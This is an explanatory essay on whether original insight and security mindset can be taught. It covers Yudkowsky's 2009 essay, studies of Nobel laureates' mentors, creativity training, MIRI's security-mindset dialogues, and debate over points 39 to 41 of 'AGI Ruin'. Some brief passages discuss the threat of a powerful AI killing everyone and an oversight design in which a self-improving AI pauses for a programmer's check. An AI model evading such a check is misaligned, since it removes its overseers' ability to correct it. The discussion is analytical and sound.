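# Yudkowsky's "Teaching the Unteachable": can original insight be taught?

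## What does "Teaching the Unteachable" argue?

"Teaching the Unteachable" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. It appeared on 3 March 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that he had started the month before. Nobody knows how to train anyone to make a discovery like Einstein's general relativity, even though a university can teach the theory itself to thousands of students. Yudkowsky asks why, and how much of that skill a teacher might be able to pass on.

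Yudkowsky had a practical reason for asking whether original insight can be taught. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute came to work mainly on what is now called AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In 2009, people at the institute called it "Friendly AI". In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute was short of "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract some by writing a book on rationality, the theory and practice of thinking well. The blog posts he used to launch LessWrong seem to have grown out of that plan.

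### Buffett, Enron and the limits of advice

The day before, Yudkowsky had published a companion post, "Unteachable Excellence", which argues against books that promise readers the secret of somebody's spectacular success. His main example is the investor Warren Buffett. Buffett has given plenty of advice, and Yudkowsky's impression is that he would tell people the rest if he knew how. Better evidence is that Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, spends huge amounts of time searching for excellent managers. It would hardly need to if anyone had a reliable method for turning bright young people into chief executives.

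One reader qualified the example, vaguely recalling that Buffett credits his mentor, Benjamin Graham, with educating a whole group of outstanding investors. If that is right, Buffett learned much of his skill from a teacher, and less of it is unteachable than it appears from outside.

Yudkowsky contrasts the secrets of superstars with techniques that ordinary people can learn, such as testing ideas by experiment or reinvesting the proceeds of investments. Nobody gets famous for using these techniques, because so many people can use them. Yet he thinks the habit of reinvestment has done far more for civilisation than Warren Buffett's talent. So one more skill that people can teach each other could do a lot of good, even if it turned nobody into a superstar.

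He also claims that avoiding failure is easier to teach than great success. Ken Lay, who chaired the energy company Enron before its collapse, can show people how not to build another Enron more easily than Buffett can show them how to build another Berkshire. Yudkowsky argues that methods for being brilliant are specific to a field, so Buffett's would not help a physicist, while the ways of being an idiot are much the same across professions. A reader replied that people are good at inventing new ways to be wrong, so no list of mistakes is ever complete. Yudkowsky's later views give this reply some support, because he came to think that security mindset, which includes the habit of questioning the assumptions behind a claim of safety, is hard to teach.

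### The discovery and the process behind it

"Teaching the Unteachable" starts by setting aside luck and inborn ability, which no teacher could convey. Yudkowsky does think people underrate the arts of seizing an opportunity and of exposing oneself to good luck. If a skill requires Einstein's brain, most people will never acquire it, but he leaves a little room even here. If one person in a million has the potential, the world has some six thousand possible Einsteins and fewer actual ones. He is interested in the remaining skills, which someone could perhaps teach but nobody does.

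Yudkowsky describes the problem as a gap between an output (the finished discovery) and its generator (whatever went on in the discoverer's head to produce it). Universities can pass on outputs because words and equations convey them well enough. But when the world needs another generator, he writes, civilisation "just holds its breath and hopes".

Yudkowsky argues that original insight is hard to convey in words because much of the work of thinking happens before any explicit reasoning, in the choice of what to think about. He calls this choice "the zeroth step", because it comes before the first step and goes by too fast for the thinker to notice. As a person works through many problems, the brain turns that experience into a skill by a process the person cannot inspect. The skill then produces quick judgements about what is important and which thought to try next. People give too much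 credit to the verbal reasoning that follows because it is easy to observe. Yudkowsky cites the history of AI as evidence, arguing that programmers would have had artificial intelligence in the 1970s if the most important parts of thought were easy to write down.

A reader pointed out that what Yudkowsky describes resembles what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Tacit knowledge includes many skills, such as riding a bicycle, but Yudkowsky cares most about what researchers often call research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches will produce results.

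### Marcello and the steering

Yudkowsky had tried to teach an apprentice, whom he calls only Marcello, to sense which AI problems led somewhere, and he wanted to find out whether anyone could teach that sense at all. Marcello was better than he was at mathematical proof and much faster. He had competed at the national level, but Yudkowsky thought that competitions leave out two things. The organisers have already decided which problems matter, and contestants hand in a finished proof and rush to the next one without going back to simplify it or learn more from it. Early on, Yudkowsky told Marcello that they pedalled equally well, but that he himself was still doing "ninety percent of the steering".

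Steering meant that Marcello would produce a proof and Yudkowsky would feel that the important insight was still missing, but struggle to say why. They would then throw the proof away, restate the problem and try another angle. Yudkowsky hoped that after enough judgments about which ideas were worth pursuing and which only put a label on their ignorance, Marcello's brain would pick up the pattern by itself.

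Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Say Not "Complexity"*, describes a conversation from before he accepted Marcello as an apprentice. Yudkowsky had asked how an AI might work out the laws of a Rubik's Cube and invent the idea of a reusable sequence of moves. Marcello answered that the AI would need "complexity" to do this and that. The word felt like a wrong move to Yudkowsky. He first explained that complexity should never be a goal in itself, but Marcello insisted that some amount of complexity must do the job. Yudkowsky then said that the word does not "concentrate your probability mass", meaning that it does not make any particular mechanism more likely than the others. Marcello had read Yudkowsky's essay on technical explanation, and he saw the point at once. He added that "emergence" has the same fault, and realised that he would have to think about how the thing might actually happen.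 "Maybe this one is teachable," Yudkowsky thought. Later the two agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached something they did not understand, to remind themselves that they still had work to do there.

Words worked better in this scene than one would expect from the 2009 essay, since a feeling of wrongness became a rule short enough to print. But this took a listener who had done the right reading, a mistake made out loud, and a second explanation after the first had failed. A book can supply the reading, but the other two require another person to be present. In *[SEQ RERUN] Teaching the Unteachable*, a thread where LessWrong readers later revisited the essay, a commenter described a classroom exercise that isolates this difference. Two students sit back to back, and one describes a picture while the other tries to draw it. In one version the student drawing may ask questions, and in the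 other they must stay silent. Learning from a book resembles the silent version, while apprenticeship, by which Yudkowsky means long, close work with an expert who keeps correcting errors, allows questions.

Marcello is almost certainly Marcello Herreshoff. When MIRI (2017) hired Herreshoff as a research fellow, it described him as one of its earliest research collaborators and noted his two honourable mentions in the Putnam, the leading university mathematics competition in North America. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...* wrote that Yudkowsky, "and to a lesser extent Marcello Herreshoff", had done a disproportionate share of the institute's work on Friendly AI. Neither source calls him the apprentice, but the first name, the competitions and the early joint work all fit, and there is no other obvious candidate.

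The two later did the research behind "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" (2013), which concerns an AI that builds a successor much like itself. A mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, so in the most obvious design each generation would have to rely on a weaker system than the one before. They also co-wrote, with others, "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014), about programs that decide whether to cooperate by proving things about each other's code. That paper came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

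The joint papers don't show whether Herreshoff learned to choose a research direction, because a list of authors doesn't reveal who chose it. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is more informative about one case. Paul Christiano arrived at a week-long workshop with an idea for letting a mathematical system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Christiano, Herreshoff, Yudkowsky and Mihály Bárász spent the week proving that successive versions could not work. A day after the workshop was scheduled to end, they had one that looked as if it might. Herreshoff took full part in this work, which followed the same discipline of discarding and reformulating that Yudkowsky describes in 2009, but the guiding idea was Christiano's. Yudkowsky had also picked Herreshoff for his competition record and then screened him in conversation, so nobody can say how well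 he would have done without the apprenticeship.

### Three obstacles and five remedies

If wordless skill comes from experience, a teacher might skip the words and put the student through the same experiences. Yudkowsky sees three obstacles to this.

Experts may not know which experiences made them good. An investor might credit a favourite book when an early loss did the real work.

Rediscovering special relativity would be excellent training for a young physicist, but every young physicist has already heard the answer. Even a vague memory that space and time shift around gives too much away, because the valuable part is staring at a blank sheet with no idea what to think next. A commenter on the rerun thread suggested the Moore method, in which mathematics students prove the theorems themselves instead of reading the proofs. This restores a good part of the experience, but the teacher still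 chooses the theorems, so students get little more practice in choosing a direction than they would in a competition.

The last obstacle is that learning still depends on luck and talent. Two apprentices could receive the same corrections, and only one might happen to develop the right skill.

Yudkowsky offers five partial remedies for these obstacles, which he labels A to E. He illustrates only some of them, but his work with Marcello includes examples of the others.

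- (A) Warn people about the blind alleys that delayed you. The advice to distrust "complexity" as an explanation is a warning of this sort.
- (B) Publish a body of thinking that came out of the wordless skill, so that a reader may catch its rhythm. Marcello did something like this when he supplied "emergence" before anyone had mentioned it.
- (C) Write down everything that words can carry, in the hope that the rest will follow. Yudkowsky's picture is of partial solutions that lie in clusters, so that finding one makes the others easier to reach. Someone who takes up the habit of saying "magic" at each gap, for instance, may get better at noticing gaps in general.
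- (D) Pass on the experiences that do repeat, for example by telling students which fields to study and which books to read.
- (E) Wait for science to describe the domain better, or help it along, until experts recognise what they have known all along and can say it outright.

The first four approaches improve a student's odds but leave some of the skill unspoken. Only E would make a skill fully explicit, and it is the only one for which Yudkowsky has a historical case.

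### From the gambler's hunch to the printed page

Before probability theory, nobody could calculate the chance of rolling three ones with three dice. An experienced gambler might have sensed that some results were likelier than others, but he could not have explained that sense to anyone. At most, he could have watched an apprentice play and corrected his bets. Today the calculation takes one line. Three six-sided dice can land in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways, and only one of these is three ones, so the chance is 1 in 216.

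An example with closer odds shows how much the calculation adds. With three dice, a total of 10 is a slightly better bet than a total of 9, even though six combinations of numbers make each total. This is because some combinations can fall in more ways than others: 3-3-3 can fall in only one way, whereas 3-3-4 can fall in three, depending on which die shows the four. Counting every case, which a schoolchild can now learn to do in an afternoon, gives 25 ways to make 9 and 27 ways to make 10. A gambler relying on feel would need something like ten thousand throws to tell that difference from chance.

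Yudkowsky uses the example of dice to show how a skill can go from unteachable to apprenticeable to publishable. People who have an unteachable skill can't pass it on to anyone. Once the skill is apprenticeable, a master can teach it through long supervision, and once it is publishable, anyone can learn it from a page. Some parts of a skill can become publishable before others. Players worked out the odds long ago, but the best poker players still have an art that they can only partly describe. Yudkowsky expects skills to become easier to teach as people learn more about the domain and the human mind, and as they systematically watch the best practitioners at work.

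The dice are good evidence for the first of these but no evidence for the other two. People developed probability theory by analysing dice rather than by studying gamblers, and it replaced the gamblers' intuition without explaining how that intuition worked. Dice are also quick to throw, so anyone can check the theory within a day. A researcher may test only a few dozen judgements about promising problems in a whole career, and wait years for each result. For research taste to follow the same path, somebody probably has to work out what makes a problem promising, which is much harder than counting the 216 possible rolls of three dice.

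### What Yudkowsky does not claim

The essay is less pessimistic than readers might remember. Yudkowsky never says that nobody can teach insight. He says he sees reason to keep trying, and he ends with the hope that parts of human rationality will make the same transition as the odds at dice, so that producing better thinkers depends less on luck and talent. The one-line summary from LessWrong's wiki, which heads the rerun thread, covers only the first half of the essay, which is roughly that people do many things without understanding how, so teaching these things is a challenge.

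Yudkowsky does not claim to have succeeded in teaching original insight. He presents his work with Marcello as a test and reports no result. He bases his claim that apprenticeship conveys something books do not on that experience and a rough count of Nobel laureates who studied under other laureates.

One reader thought the last stage of the path might not exist. Scientists have always learned their trade by apprenticeship, this reader argued, and there is no reason to expect language to describe a practice well enough for someone else to rebuild it. A better science of the mind would then improve apprenticeships and hands-on exercises but leave textbooks much as they are. Yudkowsky agrees that apprenticeship is valuable. They disagree about how far writing can go beyond it, and LessWrong was itself an experiment in teaching through writing. Some years into that experiment, in the thread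 about the institute's rigor, one participant remarked that the blogging had apparently not produced a single full-time researcher for the institute. Another replied that very talented people in mathematics and computer science were showing interest, and that a number of them had entered PhD programmes in AI. Recruitment is a poor measure of whether readers had learned to think better, but neither participant offered another.

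## Do studies of mentors and training support the essay?

Yudkowsky supports his claim about apprenticeship with a single statistic. Someone once told him that half of all Nobel laureates had been students of other laureates, but the source he cites gives 155 out of 503, or about 31%. He grants that hand-picked students and political pull may explain some of the pattern, but thinks teaching must explain part of it too.

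### How many laureates studied under laureates?

The claim that half of Nobel laureates trained under other laureates probably goes back to the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), she studied 92 American laureates and found that 48 of them, or 52%, had worked under a laureate as graduate students or assistants.

The gap between 31% and 52% may be partly due to how studies define a student. *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* (Heinze, Jappe and Pithan, 2019) also counts postdoctoral researchers, junior collaborators and people on long research visits. Other studies count only doctoral students, which gives fewer pairs.

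In *The Nobel family*, Tol (2024) traced the teachers of all 727 laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and found 360 pairs in which professor and student both won. If every pair had a different student, just under half of all laureates would have studied under another laureate. The true share is lower because some students appear in several pairs. The economist Esther Duflo, for example, had three professors who won, as Tol (2022) notes in *Nobel begets Nobel*. So the 31% that Yudkowsky cites is believable.

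The same work also found that 696 of the 727 laureates belong to a single academic family tree. *Nature* later put the figure at 702 of 736, according to the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. This is much weaker evidence than it looks. Tol's tree goes back 33 generations, and 668 of the laureates descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a 17th-century professor in Basel best known for opposing empirical evidence in medicine. His teaching probably doesn't explain discoveries in modern physics. Ordinary scientists are also nearly as well connected as laureates. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* (Chariker, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used an online database in which the largest connected family includes 85% of the laureates, but also 71% of everyone in it.

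Chariker and colleagues made a more useful comparison by counting the laureates among each scientist's academic relatives, then reassigning the prizes at random a thousand times to see what chance alone would produce. Real laureates had more laureate relatives than other scientists did, among their teachers' teachers and their students. The clustering is therefore real, but it could have several causes.

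### Teaching or selection?

Readers of the essay quickly suggested that the pattern could be a selection effect. Students compete for places with outstanding scientists, so the ones who get in are already unusually promising. Their later success could come from who was chosen for training, not from the training itself. One reader thought this effect was so strong that it was surprising how few laureates had studied under other laureates.

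Another reader pointed out that besides teaching, a laureate can give a student a powerful recommendation, contacts, the best equipment and enough grant money to avoid teaching duties. The same reader suspected that in 1930 it was hard to study physics at an elite university without studying under a laureate. In the essay's defense, someone doubted that most laureates are brilliant judges of talent, and thought even 30% was enough to make Yudkowsky's point.

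According to Chariker and colleagues' summary of Zuckerman's interviews, most laureates had chosen their mentors selectively and later chose their students just as selectively. Future laureates had usually found each other before either had won a Nobel Prize. A student can't benefit from the prestige of a prize the mentor hasn't won yet, so the prize itself explains less of the student's later success than some readers supposed. But selection could explain a great deal of it if both sides choose that carefully.

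Laureates might also favor their own students, since living laureates can nominate candidates for the economics prize. Tol compared the winners of that prize with economists who had done work good enough to win it. Laureates' students were less likely to win than other candidates once he allowed for whether their fellow students had won. Without that allowance, he found no significant difference. So laureates don't seem to favor their own students, but candidates did better if a fellow student had won recently, and Tol suspects that nominations play some role. His comparison can't show whether laureates teach well, because it includes only people who had already produced prizeworthy work, and Yudkowsky wants to know how people come to produce it.

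### Matching the mentors

An ideal experiment to separate the effects of teaching and selection would assign equally talented students to mentors at random, but this could damage the careers of students given worse mentors. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) instead tries to separate them using the records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

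Ma and colleagues matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who had similar records but didn't win one. The eleven matching features included discipline, citations, number of students and university rank, from the mentor's first publication up to the year of the prize. Among the future prizewinners' students, they counted only those who graduated before the prize. Mentors with equal reputations should attract equally good students. The future prizewinners differ in a skill they already have but that no committee has yet rewarded.

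These students did considerably better than the students of the matched mentors. The table shows how many times as likely they were to achieve three kinds of success, first in the raw data and then after adjusting for factors such as citations and number of co-authors. A "superstar" here is a scientist who has won a prize, belongs to the US National Academy of Sciences and is in the top quarter of the field for citations.

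| Outcome for the student | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | 95% interval for adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Elected to the National Academy | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Becomes a "superstar" | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues describe a rise of two to four times. The adjusted ratios are smaller and are a better guide. Of the confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, only the one for prizes comfortably excludes no effect.

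Ma and colleagues also checked whether the two groups of students had started out equal. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and a sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference. Early on, the future prizewinners' students averaged fewer citations a year than the other students, 28 against 37, and they pulled ahead only about ten years after graduating. Ma and colleagues think this suggests their estimates are conservative.

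It may instead mean that the students differed in a way the matching missed. A good student who talks to two potential supervisors may notice that one of them picks better problems, years before the citations show it. Zuckerman's laureates chose their mentors carefully. If students with good research taste look for mentors who also have it, matching on eleven public features won't remove the selection effect. Students who like slow, difficult problems would also tend to start badly and finish well, whoever taught them. Any mentoring programme that selects its applicants, including those for alignment researchers, has the same problem with selection effects.

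Having a well-connected mentor may also explain some of the advantage in prizes that remains after adjusting for how often students' work was cited. To limit this effect, Ma and colleagues looked separately at students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. The raw advantage was about the same, but a mentor can still recommend a former student decades later.

Two other findings fit Yudkowsky's account better. Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers together. If mentors mainly passed on a fashionable topic, one would expect the opposite. Students also did less well when their mentor had many others, which makes sense if apprenticeship depends on close attention. Ma and colleagues suggest that students pick up tacit knowledge, such as how to select a problem, but didn't measure it. The first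 finding may also arise because the most capable students are the most independent.

### When students lose their professors

When the Nazi government expelled Jewish scientists from German universities in the 1930s, the students left behind hadn't chosen to lose their professors, so studying them avoids part of the selection problem. *Recombinant Innovation, Novel Ideas, and the Start of Nobel Prize-Winning Work* (Ham, Quistorff and Weinberg, 2025) reports that Fabian Waldinger (2010) found the expulsions seriously harmed graduate students. This is better evidence that professors matter than the Nobel counts are. But Ham and colleagues point out that the remaining students may also have faced more competition with each other, and a student who loses a professor loses a source of references and contacts as well as a teacher.

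A single master may not be the best source of original ideas. Ham and colleagues estimate that, among future Nobel laureates, moving somewhere new every two years rather than never moving was associated with starting the prizewinning work two years sooner. The average wait was about ten and a half years. They acknowledge that the best scientists may simply get more offers to move. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018), a study of 18,856 biomedical researchers, found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to later success than graduate mentors. That could mean the most valuable lessons come late, or that postdoctoral mentors have a longer record to judge applicants by.

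### Building a laser from instructions

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied a simpler kind of learning in *The TEA Set* (1974). He interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser. Nobody succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had built a working laser, and consulting a go-between who had only read or heard about one didn't help.

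Builders didn't always know which details mattered. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without realising its importance, but a written description could easily leave it out.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim that experts know more than they write down. Selection is a less likely explanation here, because the people who failed were also trained physicists. It also supports his hope that a skill can go from apprenticeable to publishable, since once somebody knows that the leads must be short, the advice fits in a sentence. But unlike a researcher choosing a problem, these scientists were copying a device that already worked, and they could test their copy by switching it on.

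### Courses in creativity

Creativity courses try to teach originality more directly. *The impact of creativity training on creative performance* (Ut Na Sio and Hugues Lortie-Forgues, 2024) combined 169 studies from five decades. On average, training raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of an untrained group to about the 70th percentile.

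However, researchers are more likely to publish a study when the training seems to work, which inflates the average. Sio and Lortie-Forgues corrected for this in several ways, and the effect fell to between 0.29 and 0.32, or roughly the 62nd percentile. They also found that many of the studies had design weaknesses, which probably inflated the results further.

Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about discovery. A common type of creativity test asks people to think of unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Participants get credit for unusual answers they produce within minutes. The examiner chooses the problem, so the test barely involves Yudkowsky's "zeroth step", the choice of what to think about. People could get better at such tests without getting better at finding a problem worth ten years of work.

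### What became of the plan to teach rationality?

Yudkowsky tried to teach rationality mainly through writing. In the preface to *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 book of his blog posts, he said his largest mistake was not realising that the big problem was working out how to practise this way of thinking, rather than learning the theory. The concession is notable because his 2009 essay shows that he already understood the limits of words.

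The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit founded in 2012 with close ties to MIRI, emphasized practice more. It ran several-day workshops with exercises and individual conversations. In its 2015 longitudinal study, it surveyed people before a workshop and about a year later. Participants reported improvements in areas such as well-being and how effectively they pursued their goals.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the workshop. People may sign up when their lives are going unusually badly, in which case many would have improved anyway. Participants who had paid for a workshop and enjoyed it may also have rated themselves generously. The survey wasn't designed to measure whether participants got better at original research.

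## Can people be taught to notice fatal flaws unprompted?

By 2017, Yudkowsky was writing about noticing a plan's fatal flaw before anyone else points it out, which is a narrower skill than original insight. He thinks that this skill is rare, that nobody knows how to train it, and that progress in alignment requires it, because the builders of a sufficiently powerful AI may not survive their first serious mistake. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Perfect pitch, for example, is rare and very hard to teach to adults, but many good musicians don't have it.

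### Hiding the password file

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky. Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, asks why security needs special skills when programmers already have to stop their systems from misbehaving. Coral, a security professional who largely speaks for Yudkowsky, asks her to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2400 possible inputs, and perhaps 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. But an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one on purpose, so a long record without failures is weak evidence that the program is secure.

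Coral divides the skill of handling such attackers into a harder half and an easier half, ordinary paranoia, which means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file might hide it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it too. But to decrypt the file when checking a password, the computer must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may be able to steal that as well.

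Someone with security mindset also dislikes having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a design that works without that assumption. The standard solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file finds only hashes, and typing in a hash won't open an account.

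Amber sees hashing as a cleverer version of hiding the key. Coral asks why, in that case, Amber wouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of stealing each key, they would get all seven only once in ten million attempts. But the chances aren't independent, because someone who has stolen two hidden keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly and can take the other five the same way. Hashing doesn't depend on outwitting the attacker. Coral would still protect the password file in case the hash function has a weakness.

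Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. He was once discussing how to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight, and the other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that the design shouldn't depend on guessing the speed correctly. The system could measure its own improvement and pause after a set amount until a programmer had checked it. If the measurement and the pause both worked, the AI would stop for the check whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond.

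### What Coral says about teaching

Coral calls security mindset "not entirely effable", meaning that words can't fully convey it. Talent varies, but practice helps a great deal. Some people pick up programming at five from a page of code and others struggle with it at 25, but even the five-year-old gets much better with practice.

Teachers already have ways to train ordinary paranoia. Some classes have students work out how to attack everyday systems, and one professor tested students on the first 100 digits of pi so that they would have to find a way to cheat. When Amber asks how to get from there to the deeper skill, Coral offers only an exercise that is "probably not going to work".

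In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral adds that the skill is rare and distinct from both general intelligence and programming ability. People who have it can tell when others lack it. Those without it struggle to recognise who has it, so a manager with no feel for security may hire someone who just talks a lot about risk. Coral adapts this idea from the investor Paul Graham's point that chief executives without taste struggle to hire good designers.

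Coral's main evidence that the skill is rare is that the internet is so insecure. But companies often have little reason to pay for security. A reader of the first dialogue, who had taken a computer security course, described a company that hired expensive consultants after a major data breach but never took a basic step that would have stopped the same flaw from recurring. Coral also concedes in the sequel that skipping such work can be the right decision when a failure would do little damage. So the internet's insecurity is weak evidence about how many people could learn the skill.

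The same reader pointed out that marks on the course's exam formed one cluster, whereas one might expect two if people simply had the ability or lacked it. This isn't strong evidence either, because an exam may mostly test whether students remember known flaws.

### An exercise with numbers

Coral's exercise is to write down the story of why a system is safe, check that it includes all the factual assumptions, and ask whether you believe each one. The assumptions have to be neutral facts. Amber first says that the login system "works to keep out attackers", which only restates what Amber wants. Amber then says that the password is "too hard to guess", and later that it has "high-enough entropy". Coral rejects both, because "too" and "enough" depend on the designer's goals.

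What Coral had in mind was more like this:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy. If people pick passwords at random, this means at least 2^50 equally likely possibilities.
- The system rejects attempts less than one second apart.
- The attacker keeps trying for less than a month.
- The attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

Anyone can now check whether the story holds together. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so one try per second on each connection gives at most

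300,000 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^11 guesses.

There are 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, possible passwords, so the attacker has about a 1 in 1,450 chance of guessing a given one. Knowing this, a designer can decide whether to accept the risk.

The statements are also easier to doubt than "nobody can guess the password". People rarely choose passwords at random, so an attacker can start with the popular ones. The limit of one try per second applies only to guesses made through the login system. An attacker who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on their own computers, and at a billion a second they would get through all 2^50 in about 13 days. So the calculation still assumes that nobody can read the file, which is the assumption that hashing was supposed to remove. Designers can restore some safety by choosing a deliberately slow hash function.

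In MIRI's dialogue, Coral is "wildly guessing" that the exercise might train security mindset. Amber gives up after several corrections, but Coral says one failure doesn't show that Amber will never learn. As with Yudkowsky's apprentice Marcello, most of the teaching happens when the expert rejects a wrong answer. Coral admits that the original advice left out the important parts.

### Can a university course teach it?

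In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that domain expertise, such as cryptography or safecracking, is "far easier to teach" than the security mindset. He had often wondered how much of the mindset is innate, so he was interested in a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it.

Kohno's students wrote a blog reviewing the security of things like traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and their own dorm rooms. One student had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, and she considered how a thief could do the same. Schneier thought one could quibble with the analysis, but that noticing and questioning the security was what mattered. He saw nothing magical about the class, and said anyone could practise by looking at the world as an attacker would.

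The blog is encouraging, but the students knew their teacher wanted them to find flaws. To test whether they had begun to notice flaws unprompted, someone would have to watch them work on a later project in which nobody mentioned security, and compare them with similar students who hadn't taken the course. The dealership example also involves imagining a particular attack, which Yudkowsky would class as ordinary paranoia. A course could teach students to do that very well without teaching them to think of hashing the passwords.

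### Points 39 to 41

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level, is likely to kill everyone. Three points near the end are about who can do alignment research.

Point 39 concerns people's ability to notice lethal difficulties without Yudkowsky arguing them into it. He writes that this ability "currently is an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me" and that he does not know how to train it into others. He thinks it probably relates to security mindset and to being able to work in a chaotic field. He finds it hard to feel hopeful about getting real alignment work from people who waited for somebody else to persuade them.

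In point 40, he argues that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece is not enough to get great alignment work. Many of them made their names in fields where it is quickly obvious whether a result is good, and they may not do as well without that feedback. They also probably lack the necessary "mysterious gears", because these are rare. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties, have a better chance of contributing than a random person.

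Yudkowsky sets the highest bar in point 41, where he says that reading the list can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". His reason is that some of his analysis is bound to be wrong, and finding and fixing the errors takes the same ability as writing the list. Apparently nobody else wrote such a list in the roughly five years when he was busy with other things, which he takes as evidence that few people have this ability. He allows that some people may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up.

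Yudkowsky says that he himself doesn't know how to train this ability, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody does, and "currently" leaves open that he might learn. MIRI's revised version of the list, last updated on 21 May 2025, abridges this part and omits points 39 to 41, but keeps his complaint that the field of AI safety can't recognise real progress.

Yudkowsky also says in point 39 that he worked everything out from "the null string", a programmer's term for no input. In the comments he softened this to a nearly empty string, and named several writers, including Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, from whose work he had learned that the subject was important. So even he had some prompting, although nobody gave him the arguments.

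### Does progress require it?

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their views on each point. Point 39 was one of the four they most disagreed with. They summarized it as "can't train people in security mindset", but most of them objected mainly to the claim that researchers need to come up with all the arguments themselves to make progress. One said that every existing research field seems to contradict this claim. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't said whether other people might be better at training the ability. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about whether anyone can teach it.

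The team split on point 41. One member mostly agreed, but thought reading the list could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research. Another said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had, but didn't find the list very useful except for shocking people into action.

Their objection to the requirement seems right for ordinary science. A climate scientist doesn't need to have discovered climate change independently. Researchers also catch different errors, so someone could find the mistake in one of Yudkowsky's points without being able to write the other 42. His argument in point 41 shows that the field needs people who can find its errors, but not that each person must be able to find every error.

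Yudkowsky could answer that ordinary science relies on failed experiments to expose whatever its researchers miss. If the first failure of a powerful AI kills everyone, somebody has to foresee it without this help. The disagreement is then largely about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky expects some of the worst problems to appear first in dangerous systems. Several of the DeepMind researchers accepted this, but one thought they could create similar examples beforehand, and another thought they could usefully study the problems in safe settings. Success at either would reduce the need for people who can spot every problem without experiments.

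### Is it rare, and can anyone train it?

If other researchers saw little use in such a list, its absence is poor evidence that they couldn't write one. One commenter quickly produced five further safety concerns. Yudkowsky encouraged them to expand these into a post, though he said he had been trying to list more central difficulties. The commenter was also responding to his list, so the five concerns don't meet his standard of writing without a prompt. A better counterexample is a commenter who had argued in 2004 against the institute's plan to build a safe AI, and had since made a somewhat similar list of risks. Yudkowsky was therefore not the only person who could notice such problems unprompted, though such people may still be rare.

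The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, and thought training people shouldn't be that hard. He thought it was certainly very easy compared with the problem they would then have to solve. He once had no security mindset at all, and credited Yudkowsky's examples over the years with teaching him a substantial amount of it. If he is right, Yudkowsky was training people without realising how well it worked. That would also support the hope, expressed in the 2009 essay, that readers can catch the rhythm of published thinking. But Mowshowitz was judging his own progress, and he claimed to have learned only some of the skill.

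One reader replied to him that they had realised they learned the mindset during an internship many years earlier. The interns studied an encryption method that seemed very hard to break, then watched an instructor break it by attacking its assumptions, such as who had access to the hardware. They then practised breaking things alongside other bright people. Another reader asked how many interns had failed to pick up the mindset, and whether the organisers had selected people likely to learn it. The former intern guessed that nobody had flunked out, mainly because removing people from a 12-week programme would lose more goodwill than keeping them. They thought there had probably been some selection, since applicants needed referrals. As with the Nobel laureates' students, it is hard to know how much of the interns' skill came from the training.

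### The corrigibility test

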